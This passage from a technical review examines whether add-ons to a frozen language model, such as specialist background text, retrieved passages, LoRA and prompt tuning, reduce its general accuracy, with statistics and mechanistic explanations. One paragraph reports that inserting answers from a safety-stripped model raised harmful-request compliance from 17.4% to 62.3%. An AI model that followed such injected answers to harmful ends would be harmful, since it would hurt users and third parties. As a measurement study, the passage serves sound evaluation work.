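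Kaplan's remedy is to run the unmodified model twice and compare the results. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. If results flipped on 7% of the general questions between two runs of the unmodified Qwen3-8B, and on 8% with the add-on, almost all of the 8% would be sampling noise.

Researchers can also run each system several times and average the scores. Two studies appear to disagree about how much this helps. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each. They calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the error range of a typical model's score by only 14%, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a much larger benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.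 For a model that solves half of them, the smallest significant gap is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

The difference is due to what each study measured. The uncertainty in a single model's score comes mostly from the choice of test problems, which repeated runs don't change. Comparing two systems on the same problems removes most of that uncertainty, and what remains is largely sampling noise, which averaging over runs reduces. A frozen model with and without an add-on is a closely matched pair, so repeated runs should help. If all of the 8% of flips were sampling noise, running each system four times would cut the paired standard error in the six-set check from 0.34 to 0.17 points.

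Four runs on 1,135 questions should not be counted as 4,540 questions, though. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling runs this way made the error range about half as wide as it should be for new problems.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as an easier fix, unless the model will also run that way in use. At zero temperature the model always picks the most likely token, which changes the behaviour being tested. A model that answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would always get the first right and the second wrong.

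Training adds randomness too. Changing the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, produces a different add-on. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that changing the seed alone caused at least 1.55% negative flips. Hou and Wang trained their LoRA and memory add-ons with three seeds for the 4-billion-weight model but only one for the 8-billion-weight model, so the 27-point drop on LegalBench comes from a single run. Luck with the questions can't plausibly explain a drop of that size, but with another seed it might have been noticeably larger or smaller.

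### Testing several benchmarks at once

If a researcher tests six benchmarks separately at the 5% level, a harmless add-on has a $1-0.95^6=26\%$ chance of failing at least one. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) guards against this with Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the six p-values with $0.05/6$, the next with $0.05/5$, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

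Pooling all the flips into one test avoids the problem but, like an average, can hide a loss on a single benchmark. Suppose there are six benchmarks of 1,135 questions. Five have 45 losses and 45 gains each, and the sixth has 65 losses and 35 gains. The pooled count is 290 losses and 260 gains, and chance alone would produce an excess of losses at least that large about 11% of the time. For the sixth benchmark alone, the probability is about 0.2%, below Holm's first threshold of 0.8%. Kübler and colleagues therefore run a pooled test, a test of the worst benchmark and a third test that combines the separate probabilities, and flag the model if any of them detects a loss.

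An operator who requires an add-on to pass a non-inferiority test on every benchmark will reject more harmless add-ons. This rule needs no correction for false approvals, because a harmful add-on would have to pass by chance on every set it damages. But a harmless add-on with an 80% chance of passing each of six sets passes all of them only 26% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all six to 80%, with a one-point margin and 8% of answers flipping, would take about 9,500 questions per set, more than the test portions of Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain. With 1,135 questions per set, the operator would have to accept a margin of about three points on each set, but could still use a one-point margin for the six-set average.

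## What happens when specialist text is added to every question?

Li and colleagues put specialist background text before every question in what they called a stress test, and their frozen model's general score fell by more than a third. They reported this in the first version of the GAG paper, in January 2026.

### The stress test

Li and colleagues paired the frozen Qwen3-8B with each of two small specialist models, one for vaccine adjuvants (ingredients that strengthen the immune response) and one for catalytic materials. For each question, the small model first writes some background. Its prompt describes it as an expert in the field and asks for "the background knowledge related to the following question". Qwen3-8B then receives this background as ordinary text in its own prompt and answers the question. The background averages 148 tokens from the adjuvant model and 165 from the materials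 model.

No router checks whether the question belongs to the field. If someone asks who plays Red on *Orange Is the New Black*, the immunology model still writes background text and Qwen3-8B receives it.

Specialist text helps with questions from the matching field. Li and colleagues score specialist answers with BERTScore, which compares an answer with the reference using vectors that reflect the meaning of words, so a good paraphrase scores well. Immunology text raised Qwen3-8B's score on immunology questions from 56.12 to 64.07, and materials text raised its score on materials questions from 60.01 to 66.47. Text from the other field lowered scores slightly, by 1.41 points on materials questions and 1.90 points on immunology questions.

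Qwen3-8B's six-set general average fell from 42.16% (2,871 of 6,810 questions correct) to 25.49% (1,736) with the immunology text and 27.00% (1,839) with the materials text. These drops are about 21 and 19 times the standard error of 0.81 points, so chance can't explain them. Relative losses on individual sets ranged from 26% on HotpotQA with the materials text to 51% on Natural Questions with the immunology text.

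### BLADE, a milder case

The later version of the GAG paper drops the stress test. The closest counterpart it includes is BLADE, an existing system in which a small domain model also passes text to a large one. BLADE's general average is 33.96, a loss of 8.20 points, which is about half the loss that the first version reported for added text.

The bare model's scores are the same in both versions to two decimal places on all six sets, so the results can be compared directly.

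| Set | Bare model | Immunology text | Materials text | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 61.06 | 38.50 | 38.59 | 59.56 |
| HotpotQA | 28.72 | 18.24 | 21.23 | 20.18 |
| Natural Questions | 35.15 | 17.09 | 18.85 | 25.81 |
| TriviaQA | 54.36 | 34.54 | 35.24 | 42.20 |
| WebQuestions | 49.96 | 30.22 | 33.22 | 36.21 |
| PopQA | 23.70 | 14.36 | 14.89 | 19.82 |
| Average | 42.16 | 25.49 | 27.00 | 33.96 |

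The contrast between the stress test and BLADE is clearest on FreebaseQA. The stress test lowered the model's score there by more than 22 points, its largest drop on any dataset, while BLADE lowered it by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. On WebQuestions, which also takes its answers from Freebase, BLADE lowered the score by almost 14 points. The damage evidently depends on how a system writes and presents the added text, and not only on whether it adds any.

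### Why the scores fell

Li and colleagues think the added text can dilute or misdirect the model's focus. That covers two causes, misleading content and competition for attention. A third is a change in the style of the answers, which can lower exact-match scores.

The added text may mislead Qwen3-8B. The immunology model is small and was trained mainly on vaccines, so its background text on a television series may name the wrong actress, and Qwen3-8B may repeat the name. The prompt may make this worse. For specialist questions, Li and colleagues' template tells Qwen3-8B that it is an expert in the field and asks it to answer "based on the knowledge provided". If the stress test used the same template for general questions, the prompt also told Qwen3-8B to rely on the added text there. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested this kind of framing on models that answer questions about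 images. Irrelevant text usually changed more answers when the prompt presented it as possibly related to the image.

Competition for attention comes from the way a language model combines information. Its layers contain components called attention heads. When the model is about to predict a token, each head takes a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to one. Any weight on the added text is therefore weight that the question loses. A head's output is

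$$o = P + U,$$

where $P$ comes from the added text and $U$ from everything else. Suppose the added text gets a share $a$ of the attention. Blocking the head's access to that text would remove $P$ and scale $U$ up to $U/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.4$, the question contributes only 60% of what it would contribute with the text blocked.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced this effect in open models, most of them about the size of Qwen3-8B. In their example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the raw score of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3. If the scores of the other words stay the same, a drop of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" against any one of those words by a factor of ten. The researchers found that the model's internal information about Germany was essentially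 intact. A small set of attention heads had shifted some of their attention to the text about computers, and their contribution from the question had weakened.

They then blocked the path from the added text to about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, without changing any weights. Across four tasks with distracting material, this recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. Competition for attention is therefore a cause of lost accuracy in models of this size. But the four tasks, which include maths problems and medical questions with the evidence supplied, are not closed-book quizzes, so the 57% does not show how much of the 15 to 17 points lost in the stress test came from competition.

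A change in answer style alone could explain a loss of that size. A model that has just read a paragraph of scientific prose may well answer with a sentence instead of a name, and most of InstructGPT's 21-point drop in exact match in Kamalloo and colleagues' study came from how it worded its answers.

The vaccine and catalyst texts lowered scores by nearly the same amount. The scores with each text were within 0.7 points of each other on FreebaseQA, TriviaQA and PopQA, and within 3 points on the other sets. The two fields share little vocabulary, so the field of the text seems to matter little. The remaining possible causes are things the two runs shared, such as the prompt, the length of the text, its prose style and the small models' lack of general knowledge.

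Separating style from lost ability is harder. The wrong specialist's text lowered BERTScore by less than two points, but this is only weak evidence that style explains the losses. BERTScore is more forgiving of wording than exact match, but it also moves little in general. Even the right specialist's text raised it by only 6 to 8 points, so a small drop could hide a considerable loss of ability. Given the bare model's high scores, Li and colleagues may have used containment matching, which is more lenient than exact match. If so, longer answers would lower the scores only a little, and style would explain less of the loss.

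Li and colleagues could settle most of this with a few more runs, asking the same general questions with the specialist template and an empty knowledge field, then with neutral text of the same length, then with the small model's text. The successive drops in accuracy would measure the effects of the prompt, competition and the content. Reading a sample of the answers that went from right to wrong would show how many failed only on wording.

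### Retrieved passages

Most operators who add text to prompts get it by searching documents, as in the hospital assistant described earlier. Li and colleagues tested a retrieval system that added 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 passages to Qwen3-8B's prompt. In the first version of the paper, one passage gave the best specialist scores, 59.97 on immunology and 62.13 on materials. With seven passages, the materials score was 60.10, hardly above the bare model's 60.01.

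The later version repeats the sweep, but its scores without added passages are different (57.50 on materials, 53.58 on immunology), so its results are not comparable with the earlier ones. The materials score peaks at 61.14 with three passages, and the immunology score peaks at 60.78 with five. In both fields, most of the gain comes from the first passage, and the differences after that are small enough that some may be due to chance.

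Li and colleagues say more passages did not help because extra text distracts the model and lower-ranked passages are more likely to be fragments or poor matches. The first passage can also be a poor match. For a question about the adjuvant AbISCO-300, the search returned material on AbISCO-100, and Qwen3-8B in effect declined to answer.

This sweep covers only specialist questions, where the right passage can help. Evidence on general questions has to come from other work. For example, *When Not to Trust Language Models* reported in 2022 that retrieved passages can harm answers about popular subjects.

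*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports losses close to those of the stress test in a much larger model, AliceAI. The model was asked factual questions with two prompts. One contained four sample questions with answers, followed by the target question. The other also included the documents that supported the samples, and it paired the target question with related documents that did not contain its answer. The second prompt lowered the score by 30–40% in relative terms, compared with average losses of 36–40% in the stress test.

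Most of the loss in the AliceAI result probably reflects a real failure to recall or use the fact rather than a change in style. Both prompts showed the same four sample answers, which should have kept the form of the model's answers much the same. The samples may also have taught the model to expect the answer in the documents, much as an instruction to answer "based on the knowledge provided" would.

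The developers cut the relative loss to 10% by training the model on questions with irrelevant documents. An operator who has promised to keep the base model frozen can't do this. Blocking a few attention heads, as Kukreja and colleagues did, would keep it frozen, but the operator would need access to the model's internals and would have to test each model to find the right heads.

### Meaningless text

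How much of the loss comes from the mere presence of extra text? In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random letter strings, more than sixty times the length of the background in the stress test, before questions from four benchmarks. Like Li and colleagues, they turned step-by-step reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. They collected 20 answers per question with and without the strings.

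Average accuracy changed little for most models. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. On SimpleQA, a closed-book set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost the most, falling from 41.8% to 35.9%.

Accuracy on individual questions changed much more than the average did. Zhang and colleagues measured the average size of the change per question, in either direction, and the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of questions, after subtracting an estimate of sampling noise. On SimpleQA, Mistral-Large-3 lost 1.8 points on average, but its chance of answering correctly fell by 51.6 points on the worst-affected tenth. The correlation between models in which questions were affected was about zero, so an operator can't use tests of one model to identify the fragile questions for another.

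Small models trained as assistants may be more sensitive to the added text. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer relative of Qwen3-8B, lost 4.5 points on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, while the version without assistant training lost 1.0.

Even that loss is about 6% of the model's score, far below the 36–40% in the stress test, so length alone is unlikely to explain what happened to Qwen3-8B. Random letters are a mild test, though, because they contain no statement that a model could mistake for an answer, while fluent text on the question's topic can contain a wrong answer.

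This difference may also reconcile the 2022 finding with *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval systems. *URAG* added ten random documents to the ten that each system had retrieved. Accuracy held up on the task that the model already did well without documents, but it fell sharply for most systems on two other tasks. So strong knowledge seems to protect a model from random documents, while the passages that misled large models in 2022 were search results for the question.

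The effect also depends on the type of question. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA fell markedly as the amount of irrelevant text grew, while accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test, stayed fairly stable. Each HotpotQA answer requires several facts, so the model has more steps at which it can go wrong.

### When added text did little harm

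The main contrary evidence is *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, from October 2026. The method uses a frozen general model, the parent, and a copy fine-tuned for mathematics, coding or estimating the nutrients in a meal. The copy answers each question first. The parent then writes the final answer from the question, the copy's answer without its reasoning, and some instructions.

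Like the stress test, this method adds a specialist model's text to the prompt for nearly every question, including those outside the specialist's field. But across 19 pairs of models, the parent's general scores stayed within 2.2 points of its unaided scores on average, while the fine-tuned copies lost 33.2 points when used alone. The table shows percentage scores on some of the general tests.

| Test | Parent alone | Fine-tuned copy alone | Parent with the copy's answer |
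|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (coding models) | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| English reading questions (SQuAD2.0) | 86.1 | 62.5 | 83.3 |
| French reading questions (FQuAD2.0) | 81.0 | 66.2 | 78.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 77.0 | 65.9 | 78.8 |
| Noticing that a request is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The choice of frozen model does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B was one of the parents. Qwen3-8B on its own recognised all 100 requests in a sample unrelated to food. Its nutrition-trained copy recognised 8, and Qwen3-8B with the copy's answer in its prompt recognised 96.

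One important difference is that none of the 11 benchmarks is a closed-book quiz. In the reading tests, the prompt includes the passage with the answer, so the parent can check the copy's answer against it. The parent can also check the copy's answer against an instruction in the prompt, such as "use only lowercase letters". In a closed-book quiz, the parent can check the added text only against its own memory.

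The instructions differ as well. For mathematics and coding, the parent's prompt gives the original task priority, treats the copy's answer as a candidate, and asks for a correction only where there is a definite error or a broken requirement. It repeats the task at the end. Removing the repetition lowered the share of answers that met all the formatting requirements of one mathematics test from 45.8% to 36.1%, while mathematical accuracy hardly changed. If the order and wording of a prompt can matter that much, Li and colleagues' shorter template could have caused a good part of their loss.

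The added text was probably better too. A fine-tuned copy starts with all of its parent's knowledge, and even after its losses it answered 62.5% of the English reading questions correctly. The researchers also left the text out when the copy ran out of tokens, repeated itself endlessly or wrote so much that the parent had no room to answer. They did this in 3.73% of cases on the same mathematics test. The reading tests were marked by a judge model, which is more lenient about wording than exact match.

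On each of the three reading tests, the parent model still scored 2.8 points lower with the added text than without it, which would fail a strict one-point regression margin.

The researchers also measured the parent's attention, using a small Gemma model. The copy's answer received 37.4% of the attention to the prompt for questions about food, and 15.1% for requests unrelated to food, where the copy often invented nutrient values. The researchers suggest that the parent attends selectively to useful text.

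A test with harmful requests shows the limits of that selectivity. The researchers took seven models and an altered version of each with its safety training removed. On their own, the original models complied with 17.4% of harmful requests and the altered versions with 71.1%. When the prompt included an altered version's answer, the original models complied with 62.3%. The researchers point out that their instructions did not mention safety, so the original models may have checked only whether the answer did what the request asked. Similarly, an answer to a quiz question that names the wrong actress meets every requirement in the prompt. The model can reject it only by relying on its own recall, which the added text may already have weakened.

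## Do specialist weights that are always active reduce general ability?

An operator can also store specialist knowledge in extra trained parameters, which avoids adding text to the prompt that could mislead or distract the model. LoRA adds these parameters inside the layers, and prompt tuning adds them in front of the input. Both leave the base model's weights unchanged but normally affect every input. General ability fell in most published tests, but the size of the loss varied widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on how the researchers trained the added parameters.

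### What LoRA adds

In Qwen3-8B, the vectors that pass between layers have 4,096 numbers. A square frozen matrix $W$ in the LoRA formula, $h = Wx + BAx$, therefore has $4096 \times 4096$ weights, or about 16.8 million.

The rank of a LoRA is the number of rows in the trained table $A$, which equals the number of columns in the trained table $B$. Both Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used rank 8. At that rank, $A$ and $B$ each hold $8 \times 4096 = 32{,}768$ numbers, for a total of 65,536, or 0.4% of the size of $W$.

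For any input, a rank-8 LoRA changes the layer's output by a linear combination of the same eight columns of $B$. The change can therefore lie in only eight independent directions out of 4,096, but the formula doesn't limit its size.

Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the base model. Each training step then adjusts $A$ and $B$ to reduce the error on specialist examples, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment.

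Operators attach such pairs to many weight matrices at once. Li and colleagues attached them to the attention matrices, and Wang and colleagues also included the other large matrices in each layer. Higher ranks add more parameters. For Qwen3-4B, Hou and Wang put a rank-64 LoRA at about 132 million parameters, roughly 3% of the base model.

### What prompt tuning adds

Li and colleagues also tested prompt tuning, placing eight trained vectors in front of each question. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, for a total of 32,768, half as many as a rank-8 LoRA trains for one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix.

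The vectors draw some of the model's attention away from the question, as a paragraph of background text would. Unlike a paragraph, they contain no statement that the model could copy, but they were trained only to improve specialist answers.

### Losses on the six closed-book sets

Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's average across the six sets fell from 42.16% to 37.72% with LoRA and to 35.64% with prompt tuning, or 302 and 444 fewer correct answers out of 6,810. These drops are 5.5 and 8 times the standard error of 0.81 points, too large to be due to chance. They are smaller than the 8.20-point drop from adding text in BLADE, and much smaller than the 15 to 17 points lost in the stress test.

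LoRA and prompt tuning both taught the model a good deal about the specialist fields. On materials questions, LoRA raised the BERTScore from 57.50 to 67.08 and prompt tuning raised it to 67.10. On immunology questions, LoRA raised it from 53.58 to 63.26 and prompt tuning raised it to 62.40. Prompt tuning harmed general answers more than LoRA did, despite training far fewer parameters, so the size of an add-on does not reliably predict the damage.

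Li and colleagues trained on two fields but give only one general score for each method, and do not report the learning rate for either. As with added text, some of the loss in general ability may come from a change in style.

### Losses on broader tests

Wang and colleagues provide a check that depends less on short answers. In July 2026 they compared LoRA and full fine-tuning with their own method, which blends in a second model. They trained on three fields:

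- The biology data had 500,000 examples from 21 tasks, many of them about DNA, RNA or protein sequences.
- The geoscience data had 30,000 examples. Each gives measurements of waves travelling along the ground, and the model must write a list of wave speeds at increasing depths.
- The law data had 55,295 legal instructions and answers.

The general score is the average of five tests of mathematics, Chinese exam questions, following instructions, academic knowledge, and regional knowledge in many languages. Four of the tests ran with step-by-step reasoning on, whereas Li and colleagues kept it off. The table shows how many points the average lost.

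| Field | Base model | Average without training | Loss with LoRA | Loss with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Qwen3-8B | 80.56 | 17.08 | 13.52 |
| Biology | Qwen3-14B | 83.22 | 9.61 | 31.39 |
| Biology | Qwen3-32B | 85.39 | 3.74 | 25.58 |
| Geoscience | Qwen3-8B | 80.56 | 12.82 | 24.02 |
| Geoscience | Qwen3-14B | 83.22 | 8.59 | 25.07 |
| Geoscience | Qwen3-32B | 85.39 | 6.97 | 21.66 |
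| Law | Qwen3-14B | 83.22 | 13.51 | 10.26 |

All 14 trained systems lost general ability. LoRA lost less than full fine-tuning in most of the seven comparisons, but more in two. On biology with Qwen3-8B, LoRA also learned less, scoring 32.07 in biology against 37.34 for full fine-tuning. Keeping the original weights frozen therefore does not guarantee a smaller loss while the add-on is active.

LoRA reduced general ability less in larger base models, while the loss from full fine-tuning showed no such trend. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adapters that learned more of the new task forgot more of the old abilities. Their own biology results show the opposite pattern across model sizes. The 32-billion-weight model gained the most from LoRA, 35.1 points, and lost the least general ability.

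The problem also occurs outside the Qwen models. LLaMA2-13B, an older model from Meta, had a general average of 33.74 before biology training, which lowered it by 4.73 points with LoRA and by 11.27 with full fine-tuning.

These averages do not show how much random variation in training affected the results, because the repeated test runs differ only in how the model sampled its answers.

### Turning the add-on down, or training it on general data too

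Wang and colleagues tried two known remedies on the biology LoRA for Qwen3-14B. The simpler one needs no further training. It multiplies the trained change by a fixed number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that each layer computes

$$h = Wx + \gamma BAx.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the model is the base model, and at $\gamma = 1$ the LoRA has its full effect. Values in between give weights that lie between those of the two models, so researchers call this weight interpolation.

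The other remedy mixes the 500,000 biology examples with 500,000 general instruction examples during training, so the training loss also includes errors on general tasks.

| System | Biology score | General average | General loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B alone | 6.64 | 83.22 | |
| LoRA at $\gamma = 0.2$ | 8.25 | 83.22 | 0.00 |
| LoRA at $\gamma = 0.4$ | 19.05 | 83.09 | 0.13 |
| LoRA at $\gamma = 0.6$ | 27.39 | 82.15 | 1.07 |
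| LoRA at $\gamma = 0.8$ | 31.19 | 77.95 | 5.27 |
| LoRA at full strength | 32.07 | 73.61 | 9.61 |
| LoRA trained on mixed data | 34.52 | 78.52 | 4.70 |

Mixed training halved the general loss and even improved the biology score, although it used twice as many examples and more training steps.

Interpolation protected general ability better. At $\gamma = 0.6$, the LoRA kept 82% of its biology gain and lost only 1.07 points of general ability. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.6 to full strength added 4.7 points in biology but lowered general ability by another 8.5. An operator who looked only at biology would choose full strength, but a regression margin of two points would rule it out in favor of 0.6.

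Wang and colleagues compared values of the strength $\gamma$ on the same tests they report, so the result for the best value could be slightly optimistic. An operator can avoid this by choosing $\gamma$ on one set of general questions and confirming the loss on another.

### Why specialist training disturbs general answers

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, attribute the loss to interference between features. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as being a legal term, and the theory treats each one as a direction in the model's vectors. Models seem to represent far more features than their vectors have dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other, so many features must overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition.

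The overlap adds noise whenever the model reads a feature. If $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present in the vector $h$, then reading the feature gives

$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

The sum is the interference from other features. In varied text, few features are present at once, so most of the $a_j$ are zero and the sum stays small.

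Training on narrow data can merge features that the model previously kept separate. Suppose the features for "party to an agreement" and "legal obligation" always appear together in a set of contracts. The model can then merge their directions, $f_a$ and $f_b$, into one direction, $(f_a + f_b)/\sqrt{2}$. This doesn't hurt its performance on the contracts, and it reduces interference with the other features in them.

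Merging the directions distorts the model's representation of other text. When a general question contains only the "party" feature, the merged direction turns $f_a$ into $(f_a + f_b)/2$. This halves the "party" signal and adds a false "obligation" signal at half strength.

Whether this changes the answer depends on how clearly the right token was winning. Let $M$ be the lead of the right token's raw score over a rival's. The disturbance moves the final vector by $\delta h$, and the new lead is

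$$M_{\text{new}} = M - (w_{\text{rival}} - w_{\text{right}}) \cdot \delta h,$$

where $w_{\text{right}}$ and $w_{\text{rival}}$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the two tokens. If "Lima" leads "Cusco" by 1.5 and the disturbance favours "Cusco" by 1, the model still answers "Lima". If it favours "Cusco" by 2, the answer flips. Facts that the model knows only weakly have small leads and should flip first.

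This could explain the shape of the interpolation results. A LoRA at 40% strength disturbs the vectors less, so few other tokens score above the right one. As the strength rises, more tokens do, and the loss grows faster than the strength. The match is some evidence for this explanation, but others would also predict that the loss grows slowly at first.

Chen and colleagues' theory covers fine-tuning in general and simplifies a real model considerably. For example, it assumes a separate row of weights for each feature. The theory should carry over to LoRA in a limited form. LoRA can't change $W$, but the layer uses the sum $W + BA$, which can blur two features together if the required change fits within the eight available directions.

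The theory also suggests why mixing in general data helps only partly. A feature is safe only if the added data contain it, and many features are rare. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of examples, the chance that $N$ random examples all lack it is about $e^{-pN}$. Finding it at least once with 95% probability therefore takes about $3/p$ random examples, or three million for a feature that appears once in a million. The 500,000 general examples that Wang and colleagues used would have only a 39% chance of containing such a feature.

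### Distance from ordinary text

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the biology loss to the form of the data. DNA sequences look very different from ordinary prose, so learning them can shift the model away from the language patterns it learned before.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* that a model forgets more the further its output probabilities drift from the base model's. They limit the drift by training in small stages, each towards a target only slightly beyond the current model. On two of their tasks, ordinary fine-tuning degraded other abilities by more than 53%, while their method kept the degradation below 5%. They did not test methods that put the new task in separate weights, so their experiments don't measure drift in a frozen model with an add-on.

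On Qwen3-14B, the losses from full fine-tuning fit the idea that unusual data do more harm. The model lost 31.4 points after training on biology, 25.1 on geoscience and 10.3 on law, the field closest to ordinary prose. With LoRA, however, law caused the largest loss, 13.5 points against 9.6 and 8.6 for the other two fields, so distance from ordinary text can't be the only cause. The fields also differ in the number of examples and training passes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unusual data.

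### Rank

A LoRA's rank limits how many independent changes it can make. In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained LoRAs for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. They measured forgetting on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Rank had the strongest effect on forgetting.

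The paper describes two regimes that depend on the ratio $\rho = r/d$, where $r$ is the LoRA's rank and $d$ is presumably the number of dimensions the task needs. If $d$ were the model's width, $\rho$ would be far below 1 at ordinary ranks. When $\rho$ was below about 1, the LoRA damaged all subjects about equally. Above that, the damage depended on how close a subject was to medicine.

This could help explain why researchers disagree about distance, since the effect would appear only when the rank is high enough. The finding needs more support because it comes from one model and one training set, and Narula and colleagues list further validation checks they have yet to run.

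Rank also can't explain why larger models lost less in the biology tests. Wang and colleagues used the same rank for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, whose vectors have the same length, yet with LoRA the smaller model lost 9.6 points and the larger one lost 3.7.

The most practical result from Narula and colleagues is that replay, which means adding a few general examples to the training data, reduced forgetting. Their forgetting measure was 0.352 without replay, 0.180 with 50 real examples and 0.142 with 100. With 100 examples that apparently came from the model itself, it fell to 0.070, 80% lower than without replay. These examples did not reduce accuracy on the target task, MedQA, which was 78.5% with them and 78.0% without replay. Such a large effect from so few examples seems to conflict with the theory of Chen and colleagues, which predicts that 100 examples should leave almost all rare features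 unprotected. A possible explanation is that MMLU tests few of these features.

### Could gentler training avoid the loss?

The losses may come more from harsh training settings than from LoRA itself. Wang and colleagues used one LoRA configuration for every Qwen3 model, with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and did not tune it to protect general ability.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach give the best evidence for this objection in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose the right software tool for a request and fill in its inputs. They also measured nine other kinds of ability, including programming, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests.

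They compared two training set-ups that differed in the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each adjustment of the weights. The set-up with the higher values scored best on the new task but caused a great deal of forgetting. Averaged over three training seeds, the set-up with the lower values scored 1.03 points lower on the new task and retained 9.27 points more of the other abilities. The tool test used for the new task has only 97 questions, so a gap of 1.03 points is one question per run, and the two set-ups were effectively tied on that task.

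Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. With gentler settings, the model learned more of the new task than it did with a set-up modelled on an earlier study, and it lost essentially none of its other abilities. Lin and colleagues had already reported at ICLR 2026 that smaller learning rates can reduce losses of general ability while keeping comparable performance on the new task.

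Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing training settings based on both gain on the new task and retention of general ability. One of their rules picks the settings with the largest gain among those that raise the general loss by no more than a fixed margin.

A low learning rate does not by itself prevent forgetting. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of an image-and-text model on seven tasks in a row, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a thirtieth of the one in the LoRA experiments by Wang and colleagues. The model's score on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, still fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. However, learning rates are hard to compare across methods, because full fine-tuning changes billions of weights at once. Lai and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower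 for the rival method that forgot less, the kind of uneven comparison that Joshi and colleagues warn about.

### How far this applies to LoRA

In the experiments Joshi and Lin describe, fine-tuning changes the model's own weights. There is good reason to expect a similar effect in LoRA, because its training uses the same kind of loss and starts from the unchanged base model. Smaller steps should therefore keep $BA$ smaller and disturb general answers less. Weight interpolation supports this directly, because shrinking a finished LoRA removed most of the damage but little of the gain.

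Full fine-tuning can spread a change thinly over all the weights, while a rank-8 LoRA can change each weight matrix in only eight directions. A LoRA limited to small changes might therefore reach its capacity sooner than full fine-tuning, and need large changes in those directions to learn the task. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters.

Hou and Wang trained a rank-64 LoRA on 10,000 articles to make Qwen3-8B sort news, and varied the learning rate. They then tested the models on 12 LegalBench tasks, on subjects such as contracts, rules of evidence and jurisdiction. They also tried a training method from Lin and colleagues that reduces the influence of tokens that are hard for the model to predict.

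| Add-on for Qwen3-8B | News accuracy (%) | LegalBench accuracy (%) | LegalBench loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.49 | 71.91 | |
| LoRA, learning rate $10^{-4}$ | 90.29 | 44.67 | 27.24 |
| LoRA, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 86.96 | 61.08 | 10.83 |
| LoRA, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 82.18 | 68.54 | 3.37 |
| LoRA with reduced weight on hard tokens | 79.57 | 65.16 | 6.75 |

Cutting the always-on LoRA's learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ removed 60% of the LegalBench loss and kept 69% of the gain on news, but a large loss remained. Hou and Wang emphasise the run at $10^{-5}$ because its news score almost equals the 86.47% of their own memory add-on. The add-on did not lose accuracy on LegalBench, where the LoRA scored 11 points lower than the add-on.

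The method from Lin and colleagues did worst in one respect, raising the model's news score by only 0.08 points while lowering its LegalBench score by 6.75 points. An add-on can therefore do harm even when it teaches the model almost nothing.

Each row comes from a single training run, and scores can vary widely between runs. When Hou and Wang trained a rank-64 LoRA on news with three seeds, using the smaller Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on a programming test averaged 56.67% with a standard deviation of 12.21 points. If LegalBench scores vary as much between seeds, chance could account for most of the 10.83-point loss. Chance is less likely to explain why the loss shrinks steadily as the learning rate falls.

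The comparison also leaves out the most promising options. Hou and Wang changed the learning rate and token weighting, but did not reduce the strength of the finished LoRA, add general examples or try a lower rank on the 8-billion-weight model.

### Always-on weights with small losses

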